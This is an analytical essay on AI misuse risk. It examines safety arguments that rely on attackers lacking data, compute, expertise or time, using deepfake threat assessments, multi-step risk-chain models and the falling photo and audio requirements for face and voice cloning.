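# Safety arguments that rest on resource bottlenecks which later disappear

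## What a bottleneck argument claims

A bottleneck argument claims that a harm is unlikely because the likely offenders lack a resource they would need to cause it. The resource may be photographs of the intended victim, computing power, expert skill or time. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the argument to forged video, attacks on computer systems and biological weapons. AI companies use a version of it when they decide whether a new model is safe to release. The argument fails if the shortage ends, even if all of it was true when it was written.

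### A threat assessment from 2020

Deepfakes are synthetic images, sound or video made with machine learning, and many show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Tim Hwang assessed the danger they posed as political disinformation in *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment* (2020). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the study that July.

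Hwang expected crude fakes to become easier to make as the tools turned into consumer products, but judged that detection software could largely contain them. Hwang saw a greater threat over time from custom fakes made by technically skilled groups, though even these groups would be constrained by the need to hide who made the fake, the time it takes to train a model, and the availability of data. Hwang granted that even a moderately resourced campaign could get the ingredients for a custom deepfake, so these constraints would affect how skilled groups used the technique but hardly affect whether they could use it.

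Hwang's *Deepfakes – Primer and Forecast* (2020), which a NATO research centre in Riga had published two months earlier, explains the reasoning in more detail. A forger needed many recordings of the person being imitated, specialised processors at a few thousand dollars each (researchers had used up to eight), people able to build and train the model, and software, most of it free. The supply of recordings determined who could be a victim, because a model learns a face from examples and imitates it less well when it has fewer of them. Film stars and heads of government were therefore much easier subjects than people who seldom appear on camera.

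The hopeful view of detection has a similar structure. Detectors also learn from examples. A popular face-swapping app leaves many samples of its output online, which developers use to train detectors to catch its fakes. Detectors do badly on fakes from models they weren't trained on, so a forger who wants to evade them must build a new model. That takes data, hardware and skill that a casual app user does not have.

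Evidence on this point arrived within weeks. Defense One's *Deepfakes Are Getting Better, Easier to Make, and Cheaper* (2020) reported that two researchers found off-the-shelf fakes relatively easy to detect by machine, but that detection accuracy fell to around 78% once they had fine-tuned the generator, or trained it further on material they chose. That fits Hwang's division between crude and custom fakes. But a custom fake could be cheap to make. Kaufman's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact* (2020) reported that one of the two, Philip Tully of the security company FireEye, had made a convincing fake of the actor Tom Hanks with open-source code and less than $100. Tully was a professional data scientist and Hanks is a film star with decades of available footage, so the demonstration is little evidence that the limits on skill and data had weakened. It does suggest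 that money and hardware were already weak barriers.

### Four premises

Taken apart, an argument of this kind has four premises:

1. Need: the harm requires at least a certain amount of some resource.
2. Lack: the actors of concern cannot obtain that amount.
3. No way round: those actors cannot reach the same result by a route that does without the resource.
4. Duration: the need, the lack and the absence of a way round will all last for as long as anyone relies on the conclusion.

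The conclusion is that these actors are unlikely to cause the harm during that period. Hwang argues that a forger needs many recordings of the target, that a forger who wants to imitate an obscure official lacks them, that no known technique works with only a handful of photographs, and that this will remain true.

Let R(t) be the requirement, the amount of the resource that the harm takes at date t, and let A(t) be the amount that the actor can obtain at that date. Need and lack together mean that R(t) > A(t) today. The shortage protects people only while the margin, R(t)/A(t), is above one. Duration is the much stronger claim that R(t) > A(t) at every date from today to the end of the period of reliance. The inequality must also hold for every route to the harm, including routes that the analyst never considered.

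Whether a bottleneck is reassuring depends on what counts as the harm. Hwang observed in the primer that disinformation campaigns did well with "cheapfakes", which take almost no technical skill, such as slowed-down footage that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, or a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman captioned as the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982. If the harm is the spread of many political deepfakes, cheapfakes are a reason to expect less of it, because propagandists don't need the harder method. But the bottleneck offers no reassurance if the harm is a deceived public, since cheapfakes can deceive people without the scarce resources. Hwang warned that deepfakes might distract from the wider problem of disinformation.

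The argument also depends on who the actors are. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Hwang's threat model centred on disinformation campaigns. *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society to similar remarks by Hwang, objected that deepfakes were already ruining lives in another way. It cited a count by the company Deeptrace Labs of roughly 15,000 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were sexual; 99% of those put women's faces into pornography without their consent. A man who wants to humiliate a woman he knows does not need to sway an election or evade forensic detection. The objection does not refute Hwang's reasoning about propaganda, but a reader who applied that reasoning to deepfakes in general would have been badly wrong. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes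 We Missed*, makes a similar complaint about nearly a decade of detection research. Researchers followed a threat model from 2017–2019 and prepared for manipulated video of public figures, but in Raza's account the harms that came were substantially different.

### Data, compute, expertise and time

Four resources recur in these arguments. Data means material about the target, such as photographs or voice recordings, and sometimes the examples from which a model learns. Compute is processing power, whether owned or rented. Expertise is knowledge and practised skill, including tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by practice or from a teacher. Time is how long the work takes people or machines. Helmus (2022) reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that the model behind a well-known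 series of fake Tom Cruise videos took two months to train. Money is not on the list because actors use it mostly to obtain the other resources, for example by renting processors or paying specialists.

The wish to avoid attribution, which Hwang listed alongside time and data, is a motive rather than a resource. A propagandist with ample resources may still hold back for fear of exposure, and cheaper tools will not necessarily change that. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study of people who make such content and people who defend against it, found that legal fears, reputation and social context restrained the use of deepfakes, and contrasted this with the usual explanations of quality, cost and distribution. Such restraint can outlast a shortage, or end suddenly while the shortage remains, for example if a government stops caring about exposure. Treating the motive and the shortage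 as one bottleneck makes it hard to tell which is providing the protection.

AI can close the gap from the actor's side by substituting for expertise or saving time. Uplift is the usual term for the resulting improvement in a person's performance, compared with doing the same task without AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that measures this improvement against a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

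How widely uplift spreads depends partly on who can get the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. It can do neither once it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and run it themselves. An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Someone who lacks a capability today may therefore gain it with no effort of their own when someone else releases a model.

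### Hard now, and hard until when

An analyst can support the claim that something is hard now by looking at prices, published methods and what people have managed to do. The claim that this difficulty will protect us until 2030 is a forecast. Evidence of present difficulty gives it some support, but only when combined with an estimate of how fast the requirement is falling and how fast the actors' means are growing. Policymakers nearly always need the forecast, because laws, budgets and decisions to release a model stay in force for years.

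Hwang's assessment moves from the present to the future without marking the step. It uses the *current* state of detection to argue that crude fakes can be kept at bay, then says that the constraints on skilled groups "will" apply, without giving a date. The primer does the same in a passage on scripts. It says that because deepfake models had no understanding of context, many of them would rely on human writers for persuasive scripts for "the foreseeable future". Three months later, Kaufman reported that the language model GPT-3 could produce text that people found difficult to tell from human writing. Deepfake models still had no understanding of context, but a different kind of model could now write the scripts. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, later noted that advances in generative AI had also considerably reduced the limits on data and processing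 power.

Hwang expected conditions to change. The primer predicts that the balance of costs and benefits will shift towards wider use, and the CSET assessment recommends better tracking of capabilities, on the grounds that researchers documented their work too inconsistently for outsiders to follow progress. But neither gives a date or measurable threshold after which a reader should stop relying on each constraint.

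Such omissions are common outside AI too. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army, defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that an organisation's plans depend on. It treats assumptions as projections that hold for some period and should be tested against a planning horizon, and notes that few organisations ever write down all the important ones. Dewar's later book of the same title adds that assumptions that were once explicit can become so routine that nobody thinks to question them. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed a booming economy. The planner was surprised, then agreed that a downturn deserved some thought, but the market turned before the company had finished thinking about it. The wording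 of a bottleneck argument can also hide its assumption. "Making a convincing fake requires thousands of images" sounds like a claim about fakes in general, but it describes only the methods of a particular year.

Cryptographers handle this problem better. They rely on a pure bottleneck argument, that a cipher protects a message because breaking it would take more computation than any attacker can muster. *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates ciphers by security strength in bits, where each extra bit roughly doubles an attacker's work. It accepts a strength of 112 bits, the level of 2,048-bit keys in the widely used RSA system, through 2030, but disallows it for protecting new data after that. NIST calls the period in which data under a given cipher stays safe the "algorithm security lifetime". It tells organisations to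 compare this period with how long their data must stay secret, because an adversary may store an encrypted message now and read it years later. Cryptographers do have an advantage, though, because they can estimate the work of an attack as a number of operations, and nobody has a comparable unit for laboratory skill.

AI developers can use a safety case to state how long they expect a bottleneck argument to hold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary AI model. The sketch rests on an inability argument, the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists as one of four ways to justify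 safety. Its stated assumptions include a buffer for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus an allowance for further training. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, but it states how long the argument is assumed to hold, so a reviewer can dispute that assumption.

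### Why analysts argue this way

Many bottleneck arguments are true when they are made. Training a good face model in 2020 took hardware, skill and a stock of footage, and Helmus noted in 2022 that the deepfakes people had feared in the 2020 American election did not appear.

Bottleneck arguments can also be checked. Anyone can find out how many images a published method used, what the processors cost, or whether a newcomer managed to repeat the work. Warnings about deepfakes were often much vaguer. Hwang's primer quotes a 2019 newspaper headline, "We Can No Longer Believe What We See", a prediction that would be difficult to test. Asking who would make a deepfake, with what resources, and why they would prefer it to a misleading caption brought the discussion back to particular people and their means. This reasoning did not have to lead to complacency. In August 2020 ETCentric, the news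 site that carried Kaufman's article, reported that Hwang did not regard deepfakes as an imminent threat but still thought society should invest in defences.

Still, a correct forecast supports the argument less than it seems to. Few deepfakes may have appeared in the 2020 election because they were too demanding to make, or because propagandists could have made them but found cheap labour and crude edits good enough, which was how Hwang himself saw Russia's Internet Research Agency. If the first explanation is right, more deepfakes should appear in politics as they become easier to make. If the second is right, that change might make very little difference.

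## How a shortage lowers risk, and how it stops doing so

A shortage seldom makes a harm impossible. It usually makes one stage of the work likely to fail, and how far that protects people depends on the other stages and on how many offenders try. Risk analysts describe the whole as a chain: an offender must pass every step, from forming a plan to carrying it out, and failure at any step ends the attempt. If offenders make N attempts a year and pass the steps with chances p1, p2 and so on up to pn, the expected number of successes a year is

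E = N × p1 × p2 × … × pn

Each chance is conditional on passing the earlier steps, so p3 is the chance that an attempt passes the third step once it has passed the first two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates of AI misuse on this structure and multiplies the result by the harm from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same structure to nine kinds of cyberattack and splits N into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year.

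One chance in this chain is that of passing the scarce step, which depends on whether the actor's means A(t) exceed the requirement R(t). Offenders differ in their means, so at any date only some have enough of the scarce resource. The chance of passing is roughly the share of attempts made by people whose means exceed the requirement. It rises as the requirement falls, but not always gradually. If most would-be offenders have similar means, the chance stays near zero while the requirement drops a long way, then climbs steeply once the requirement reaches a level that most of them can meet.

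### A worked example

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to cause a harm that takes four steps, and the chances of passing them are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) The product of the chances is 0.01, so 10 attempts succeed. The third step is the bottleneck. If the chance of passing it rises to 0.5, the number of successes rises to 50, and if the step disappears, it rises to 100.

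Changing the third step alone cannot raise the number of successes above 100. That number is E = N × p × Q, where p is the chance of passing the scarce step and Q is the product of all the other chances. If p rises to p′ and nothing else changes, successes grow by a factor of p′/p, which is at most 1/p because a chance cannot exceed one. In the example, this limit is 10 for the third step but only 2 for the first or the second. The limit for two steps together is the product of their separate limits, so removing the third and fourth steps would multiply successes by 10 × 2.5, to 250.

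The ceiling is somewhat reassuring, because the remaining steps still stop 900 attempts in 1,000 after the bottleneck has gone. But the ceiling is highest where the shortage protects most. If only one attempt in 10,000 passes a step, losing that step could multiply successes by as much as 10,000.

Analysts define bottlenecks differently. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses the word for an attack stage that poses significant hurdles for the attacker and, as Murray and colleagues describe it, sets the threshold at a tenth of the resources that the whole attack takes. Their own methodology puts more weight on the likelihood of passing each step, which they think may carry over better from one kind of risk to another. The two measures can give different results, and only the chance of passing a step limits the whole attack's chance of success. A well-funded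 group may pass a step that takes many resources every time, but often fail at one that takes few resources and depends on luck.

### Which actors the chain favours

The chain also affects who is likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater danger of a biological attack comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with large resources. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises the steps in their chain as a malicious or misguided intention, an idea, biological data, a live agent, testing and release. They gave each actor a level of power and assumed that power follows a power law, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones. In their model, the steps are independent, and the chance of passing each one rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest actors to near one for the strongest.

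They concluded that if an attack happened, the perpetrator would probably be a highly powered actor, even though weaker actors are more numerous. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. It has 10,000 weak actors, who each pass any step with probability 0.1, and 10 strong actors, who each pass with probability 0.9. Over five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the weak actors (10,000 × 0.1⁵) and 5.9 for the strong ones (10 × 0.9⁵). Over two steps, the figures are 100 and about 8. Each extra step multiplies the strong actors' advantage by nine, so the weak actors' greater numbers can outweigh it only when the chain is short.

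Sandberg and Nelson found the same reversal in their model. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source of an attack. A tool that makes a step unnecessary therefore raises the total risk and can also change which people a threat model should describe. Their result concerns who would carry out an attack if one occurred, not how likely an attack is.

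Sandberg and Nelson found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit actors. Montague (2023) builds on this point in a reply to them, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. Montague argues that a single stage of testing is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the stages before it, so only highly resourced actors could develop a new agent with global consequences. In Montague's view, neither biotechnology nor AI makes that stage easier, because it depends on real-world observations that nobody can compute. The size of the factor is Montague's judgement, not a measurement, and the argument covers only novel agents. Montague presents the argument as a correction, saying that Sandberg and Nelson placed most of the danger with weak actors. Their abstract says that only of short chains of steps, so the two papers are closer than Montague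 suggests.

### What else changes when a step gets easier

The 1/p ceiling holds only if the number of attempts and the other chances stay the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models how an AI assistant changes an attempt's chance of success for a given investment of time, and explicitly assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. This assumption simplifies the calculation but is unlikely to hold if difficulty changes a lot. Most people who expect to fail at the third step never start, so N excludes them. Some of them will start once the step gets easier. If the third chance in the example rises to 0.5 and attempts double, 100 succeed, as many as if the step were removed and nobody new tried. If attempts triple, 150 succeed, which is above the ceiling.

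In their cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues call growth in the number of attacks "volume uplift". They reason that attackers who fail less often waste fewer resources and make more profit, which may draw in others. No single factor drove the increase in harm across their nine scenarios. The number of actors, the chance of success and the damage per attack varied in importance, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. These results are tentative because nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and for the rest the researchers relied on a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts.

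Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, accounts for both new ability and new attempts. Righetti models individuals and very small groups, and assumes that future AI systems pass two thresholds for helping them while nobody adds safeguards. The number of people able to carry out an attack then rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti also assumes that the share who would try doubles among people without a specialist doctorate. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Risk rises roughly sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti assumes are much less likely to try. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's 90% range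 for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the model is more useful for understanding how the risk arises than for determining how large it is.

When an attack takes less effort, people may also need less determination to attempt it. The blog post *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* predicts that as technology advances, a catastrophic attack will require less motivation, as well as less knowledge, talent and resources, and that more people will try as a result. If that is right, the rarity of past attempts is weak evidence of how many to expect later.

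Changes elsewhere in the chain can also reduce the danger. Defenders who see one step getting easier may strengthen another, and police may catch more would-be attackers. Murray and colleagues note that attackers, defenders and police constantly adapt to one another, and their forecast of more successful attacks explicitly assumes that defences do not improve.

Multiplying the pass rates for each step gives the wrong risk if the steps are correlated. Suppose a harm has two steps and a tenth of offenders could pass each. If the steps are independent, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. But if the same skilled tenth can pass both, one attempt in ten succeeds, and multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 understates the risk tenfold. In that case, removing one step wouldn't help any more offenders succeed, because the other step stops the same people.

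The reverse pattern is more dangerous. Suppose that half of offenders could pass each step, but that the halves barely overlap because most good programmers cannot talk their way past a receptionist and most good talkers cannot program. If only one offender in a hundred can do both, 1,000 attempts give 10 successes. Removing the second step raises that to 500, whereas an analyst who knows that half of all offenders can pass that step would expect successes to double at most. The ceiling still holds, but only if p is the chance of passing the step among attempts that would pass all the others. Here that chance is 10 in 500, or 0.02, which allows a fiftyfold rise. Murray and colleagues guard against part of this problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous step has succeeded.

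A single tool may also help at several steps. In the four-step example, a tool that raises every chance by half lifts successes from 10 to about 51. That is slightly more than the gain from raising the third chance fivefold, but an evaluator looking for a dramatic improvement at any one step would miss it. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, did a similar calculation with scores from an early OpenAI experiment. A hundred participants had written answers to five planning tasks, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as chances of passing five steps and multiplied them. The overall chance was 0.005 for the internet-only group and 0.017 for the chatbot group, a 3.4-fold increase that requires an average gain of only about 28% per step.

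The result illustrates how gains compound, but it is weak evidence about real danger. A good mark for a written plan does not measure the chance of carrying it out, and OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Walsh called the scenario notional and warned that its terms are not independent. Still, the specialists Righetti interviewed described the defences in similar terms. Many said that no single technical step blocks every attempt, and compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing several slices can have a multiplicative effect.

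### Four ways a requirement falls

A requirement can fall because the same approach now needs less money or data. Processor time may drop in price, or a better algorithm may get the same result from fewer examples. This kind of decline gives the most warning, because analysts can track a price or quantity over several years, estimate its halving time, and work out roughly when a particular group could meet the requirement.

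Substitution gives much less warning. A harm requires only what its easiest route requires, so a new route can lower the bar even if the old route's requirements stay the same. Hwang's cheapfakes were such a substitute, since a misleading caption needs no face model. When either of two independent techniques is enough to pass a step, Murray and colleagues calculate the chance of passing as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). If the old way past the third step works with chance 0.1 and a new one works with chance 0.4, an offender who can try both passes with chance 0.46, and successes in the four-step example rise from 10 to 46. An analyst who follows only the old technique would see no change. In 2024 Walsh gave the chain the same steps with and without AI, arguing that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. That simplification was reasonable at the time, but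 it assumes that substitution does not happen.

A shared fixed cost is an expense that one party pays once and others then avoid. Suppose that a model costs $1 million to train and $100 to use. The first user needs just over $1 million, but if the developer publishes the model, everyone after that needs only $100, a 10,000-fold drop in a day. Whoever pays usually has a legitimate purpose, and the people who later misuse the work don't need to have organised, raised money or even known that it was under way. Philip Tully's fake of Tom Hanks was cheap partly because other people had already written the code. To anticipate a drop like this, an analyst has to watch what well-funded developers are building and whether they intend to release it, rather than the budgets of likely offenders.

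Fourth, someone or something else may supply the skill. The task is as hard as before, but the offender no longer has to master it. Criminals have always been able to hire help, which turns a shortage of expertise into a need for money and contacts. A hired expert can refuse, cheat the client or go to the police, and has time for only so many clients. An AI model can advise many people at once, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot turn any of them away. But a user who cannot recognise bad advice from a model may follow it. In late 2025, the simulated experts in the study by Murray and colleagues predicted that the AI tools of the time would mislead some attackers and slow them down. The estimated risk fell in two of the nine scenarios, which the researchers attributed partly to this effect and partly to the simulated experts' uncertainty ranges being narrower than the baseline's.

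These routes often combine. For example, an open-weight model that can teach a skill spreads a fixed cost across many users and supplies expertise, and it may also let people skip a step that used to need a specialist.

### Information and physical material

A fall in the requirement spreads further when people can copy the resource. One person can send copies of a file, a design or a set of instructions to a million others. Each copy costs almost nothing, and nobody can reliably recall the copies already made. A processor, a chemical or an hour of a technician's work serves only one user at a time, so someone has to supply another unit for a second user.

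A limited supply of a physical resource therefore caps how many attempts can pass a step, which the chances in the chain do not capture. In the earlier example, once the chance of passing the third step has risen to 0.5, 250 of 1,000 attempts reach that step, 125 pass it and 50 succeed. If passing it uses up one unit of some material, and offenders can obtain only 60 units a year, at most 60 attempts get through and about 24 succeed. Doubling the number of attempts makes no difference. A published method has no such limit, so if twice as many people try, twice as many can use it.

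Governments can count, license and seize material, and sellers can check who is buying it, but such measures work less well on knowledge. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biological information is overtaking biological materials as the main security concern, and that existing security approaches in biology are poorly suited to managing that information. If information has become the easier way to get what a scarce material provided, a bottleneck argument that relied on the material may need rethinking even while the material stays under guard.

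Few resources are purely physical or purely informational. A trained model is a file, but running it takes processors. A written protocol is easy to copy, but the skill needed to carry it out is not. Information can also make a physical supply go further, as when a better algorithm lets the same processors do more work. And some information is easy to copy but hard to get in the first place. A published face model gives everyone the general ability to imitate faces, but it contains no pictures of a particular private person, so somebody has to take those and put them where a stranger can find them.

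## Data about the target: photographs and voice recordings

In the late 2010s, most people had some protection from forgery because so few pictures and recordings of them were online. The published methods took hundreds of photographs of a face or many minutes of clear speech, and few people outside public life had that much publicly available. By 2026, one photograph or a few seconds of speech could be enough. Face and voice researchers both achieved this by training a general model once on other people's data, so that they needed very little from each new target.

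### Why early face swaps needed so many pictures

The word "deepfake" comes from the Reddit username of someone who put film stars' faces on the bodies of pornographic actors. Samantha Cole, the Motherboard editor who first reported on the videos, described the method in February 2018 in NPR's *In An Era Of Fake News, Advancing Face-Swap Apps Blur More Lines*. The forger gave an algorithm hundreds of photos of one person's face and a video to put it on, and a few hours later had a realistic fake. Celebrities, pornographic performers and politicians were easy targets because so many pictures of them were public. Reddit users were already asking whether they could do the same to people they knew, using pictures from Facebook or Instagram. Cole thought this was "definitely possible, if you have enough images of someone".

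Other accounts give a higher number. *If Mona Lisa Could Talk*, a news item about research from 2019, gives thousands of images as typical. The two figures are closer than they look, because each video frame counts as an image. One minute at 25 frames a second supplies 1,500 images, though many are nearly identical.

Early systems needed this much data because they learned each pair of faces from scratch. In the classic design, one part of a neural network compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers that capture features such as expression and head angle. Two other parts, one for each person, rebuild a face from those numbers. After training, the forger compresses a frame of person A and rebuilds it with the part trained on person B, which gives B's face with A's expression. The network starts with no information about faces, so everything it learns about how B looks in profile,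 in shadow or laughing has to come from pictures of B. If none of them shows B laughing, the network will probably get the laugh wrong. To imitate person C, the forger has to start the training again.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) described the same problem in synthetic video of people speaking. The most realistic systems of the time had tens of millions of parameters to train for each person, which required several minutes of video or a large collection of photographs, as well as hours of processing.

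### Learning faces once

Zakharov and colleagues, who worked at Samsung's AI centre in Moscow and a nearby institute, first trained a general model on a large collection of videos of different people talking. In each round the system received eight frames of one person and had to produce another frame of the same person in a different pose. Over many rounds it learned what heads have in common and how they move. For a new person, it then needed only what distinguishes that face from others, which it could estimate from a handful of photographs or even one. The general training is an example of the one-time, shared work described in the previous section, and it uses pictures of other people.

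To test the results, the researchers showed people three pictures of the same person and asked them to find the one that was fake. When the system had one photograph of the target, viewers found the fake 43% of the time in the better of two versions. With eight photographs the figure was 39%, and with 32 it was 33%, no better than guessing.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that the improvement came from training the general model on more videos of other people. In that experiment, the general model had learned from about a tenth as many videos, and viewers spotted the fakes 61% or 62% of the time whether the system had one, eight or 32 photographs of the target. With the larger set of videos, the figure for a single photograph fell from 62% to 43%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test videos, but it fits another of the group's results. When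 the group replaced the general model's first estimate of the person with random numbers, further training on the person's photographs produced no plausible images.

This was a limited laboratory demonstration. Viewers judged small still images rather than video. There was a noticeable mismatch when one person's movements drove another person's face, which is what an impersonator would want. From about 2020, research systems could use a single photograph to swap a face into existing footage.

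### What RAND said in 2022

In July 2022 Helmus wrote for RAND that well-crafted deepfakes require "high-end computing resources, time, money, and skill". Helmus's example, a series of Tom Cruise videos, took two months of training, many hours of authentic footage, two graphics processors at $5,795 or more each, a frame-by-frame check for visible errors, and an actor who could mimic Cruise's mannerisms. Helmus concluded that amateurs could not make high-quality videos "at least for now", and expected later ones to cost less and need less footage.

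This was a fair account of the best fake video of the time, and the hedge was sensible, but it was of little use for judging what a less ambitious forger needed. The same paper lists a website that turned uploaded photographs, mostly of women, into images in which the subject appeared to be nude, a service that animated photographs of dead relatives, and apps that put a user's face into film clips. None of these required hours of footage or a talented actor. One photograph may be enough for a picture meant to humiliate a girl in front of her class, even though a video that must convince 16 million viewers may take hours of source material.

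Helmus was writing about disinformation, for which quality plausibly matters more, and noted that the threat was already real for many women. The sentence about high-end computing, like Hwang's reasoning about propaganda, could not be used to judge whether private people were safe.

### Twenty images and fifteen minutes

Public tools for making still images improved quickly after that. A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, and several companies have released such models with open weights. These models can depict people but cannot reproduce the likeness of a particular private person. A user can add that likeness by training a small supplement to the model on photographs of the person, which takes far less data and computing than training a new model.

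In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found 34,439 of these variants tagged "celebrity" on one large model-sharing site. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened and four months after the RAND paper. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a developer released an open-weight image model that was easier to customise. In December 2024 alone, users added almost 2,400.

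Their often-quoted figure that 96% of these models target women comes from a separate, smaller sample. The researchers labelled 15,349 model variants on two sites by hand and found 2,083 meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. Many of the variants showed signs that their makers intended them for sexual images.

The figures for effort need more caution. Hawkins and colleagues report that a variant takes as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer, but they took these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials and did not test them. They generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so their study does not show how well a variant trained on 20 images works. Makers of some of the most popular variants reported using around 200 images. This suggests that extra photographs still improved the result, and that a recognisable picture required far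 fewer than a careful forger would choose to use.

Someone who downloads a finished variant needs no photographs, because its maker has already collected them. A few people made a large share of the variants. The uploads came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had published 975 variants.

Most of the popular targets were the kind of people Cole had named in 2018. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 46 depicted people who work in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 pornographic performers and 13 internet personalities. These counts don't show how often private people are targeted, because people tend to share models of those whom strangers will recognise, and someone who makes a model of a classmate has little reason to publish it. Even in this collection, more than 1,000 variants had tags that referred to Instagram, and one target had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Hawkins and colleagues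 also cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of a sexually explicit deepfake.

### Voices: from twenty minutes to a few seconds

Histories of voice cloning usually begin in November 2016, when Adobe demonstrated a program called VoCo. Given about 20 minutes of someone's speech, it could make the voice say anything a user typed. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) described it as a research project and not yet a product, although some later articles treat it as a released tool. VoCo is also an awkward starting point for a trend in data requirements, because the version on show did not use deep learning, as Zeyu Jin, one of its developers, explained in fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* Neural systems of the period could need much more speech. According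 to Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, a neural model of a single speaker could take around 20 hours of recordings, while a model that learned 108 speakers together needed about 20 minutes from each.

In 2017 the Montreal company Lyrebird announced that it could copy a voice from one minute of audio. Its first samples imitated Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. NVIDIA's *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio* called them "not completely believable" and reported that Lyrebird had set no date for giving developers access. In February 2018, New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* reported that Lyrebird had opened a service in 2017 that let anyone make a digital copy of their own voice.

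Arık and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu explained how the requirement could fall so far. They first trained a general speech model on 820 hours of recordings from 2,484 people. To add a new voice, they could either adjust this model with a few samples of the person or use a second network to estimate the speaker's characteristics directly from the samples. The latter took seconds. Both methods could produce a recognisable voice from as little as one short sample.

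The cloned voices did not sound natural, though. Listeners rated real recordings 4.66 out of 5 for naturalness, the best clones from a single sample 2.93, and the best from ten samples 3.16. The general model scored only 2.61 before any cloning, so a shortage of target recordings was evidently not the main limit on naturalness. Arık and colleagues expected better general models to produce better clones.

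Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, presented VALL-E, a Microsoft system that imitated a voice from a three-second recording. Its ability to do this for people it had never encountered was more original than the short sample, which news coverage concentrated on. Wang and colleagues point out that systems from 2018 had already produced good speech from three-second samples, provided the speaker resembled those in the training data. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of speech by more than 7,000 people, at least a hundred times as much as the systems it was compared with. In one of two tests, listeners rated its speech as natural as real recordings. According to its developers, a successor described in *VALL-E 2* (2024) was the first system of this kind to match human speech.

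The sample length therefore fell steeply between 2016 and 2018 but hardly at all afterwards, when most of the progress was in quality. Anyone who computes a halving time from the headline figures alone will miss this and will also be comparing a product demonstration with research papers.

By 2026, cloning a voice from a few seconds of audio was routine. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026) describes clones made from samples of that length, which listeners found easier to follow in a noisy setting than the original speakers. The samples did not have to be recorded in a studio. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 100 public figures from interview and podcast clips that averaged about 12 seconds.

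### What listeners can still hear

The length of recording needed to clone a voice is a poor measure of danger unless the clone convinces people. To test this, some researchers ask listeners whether a voice is human or synthetic, and others ask them whether two recordings come from the same person. A fraudster who impersonates someone needs a clone that passes both tests.

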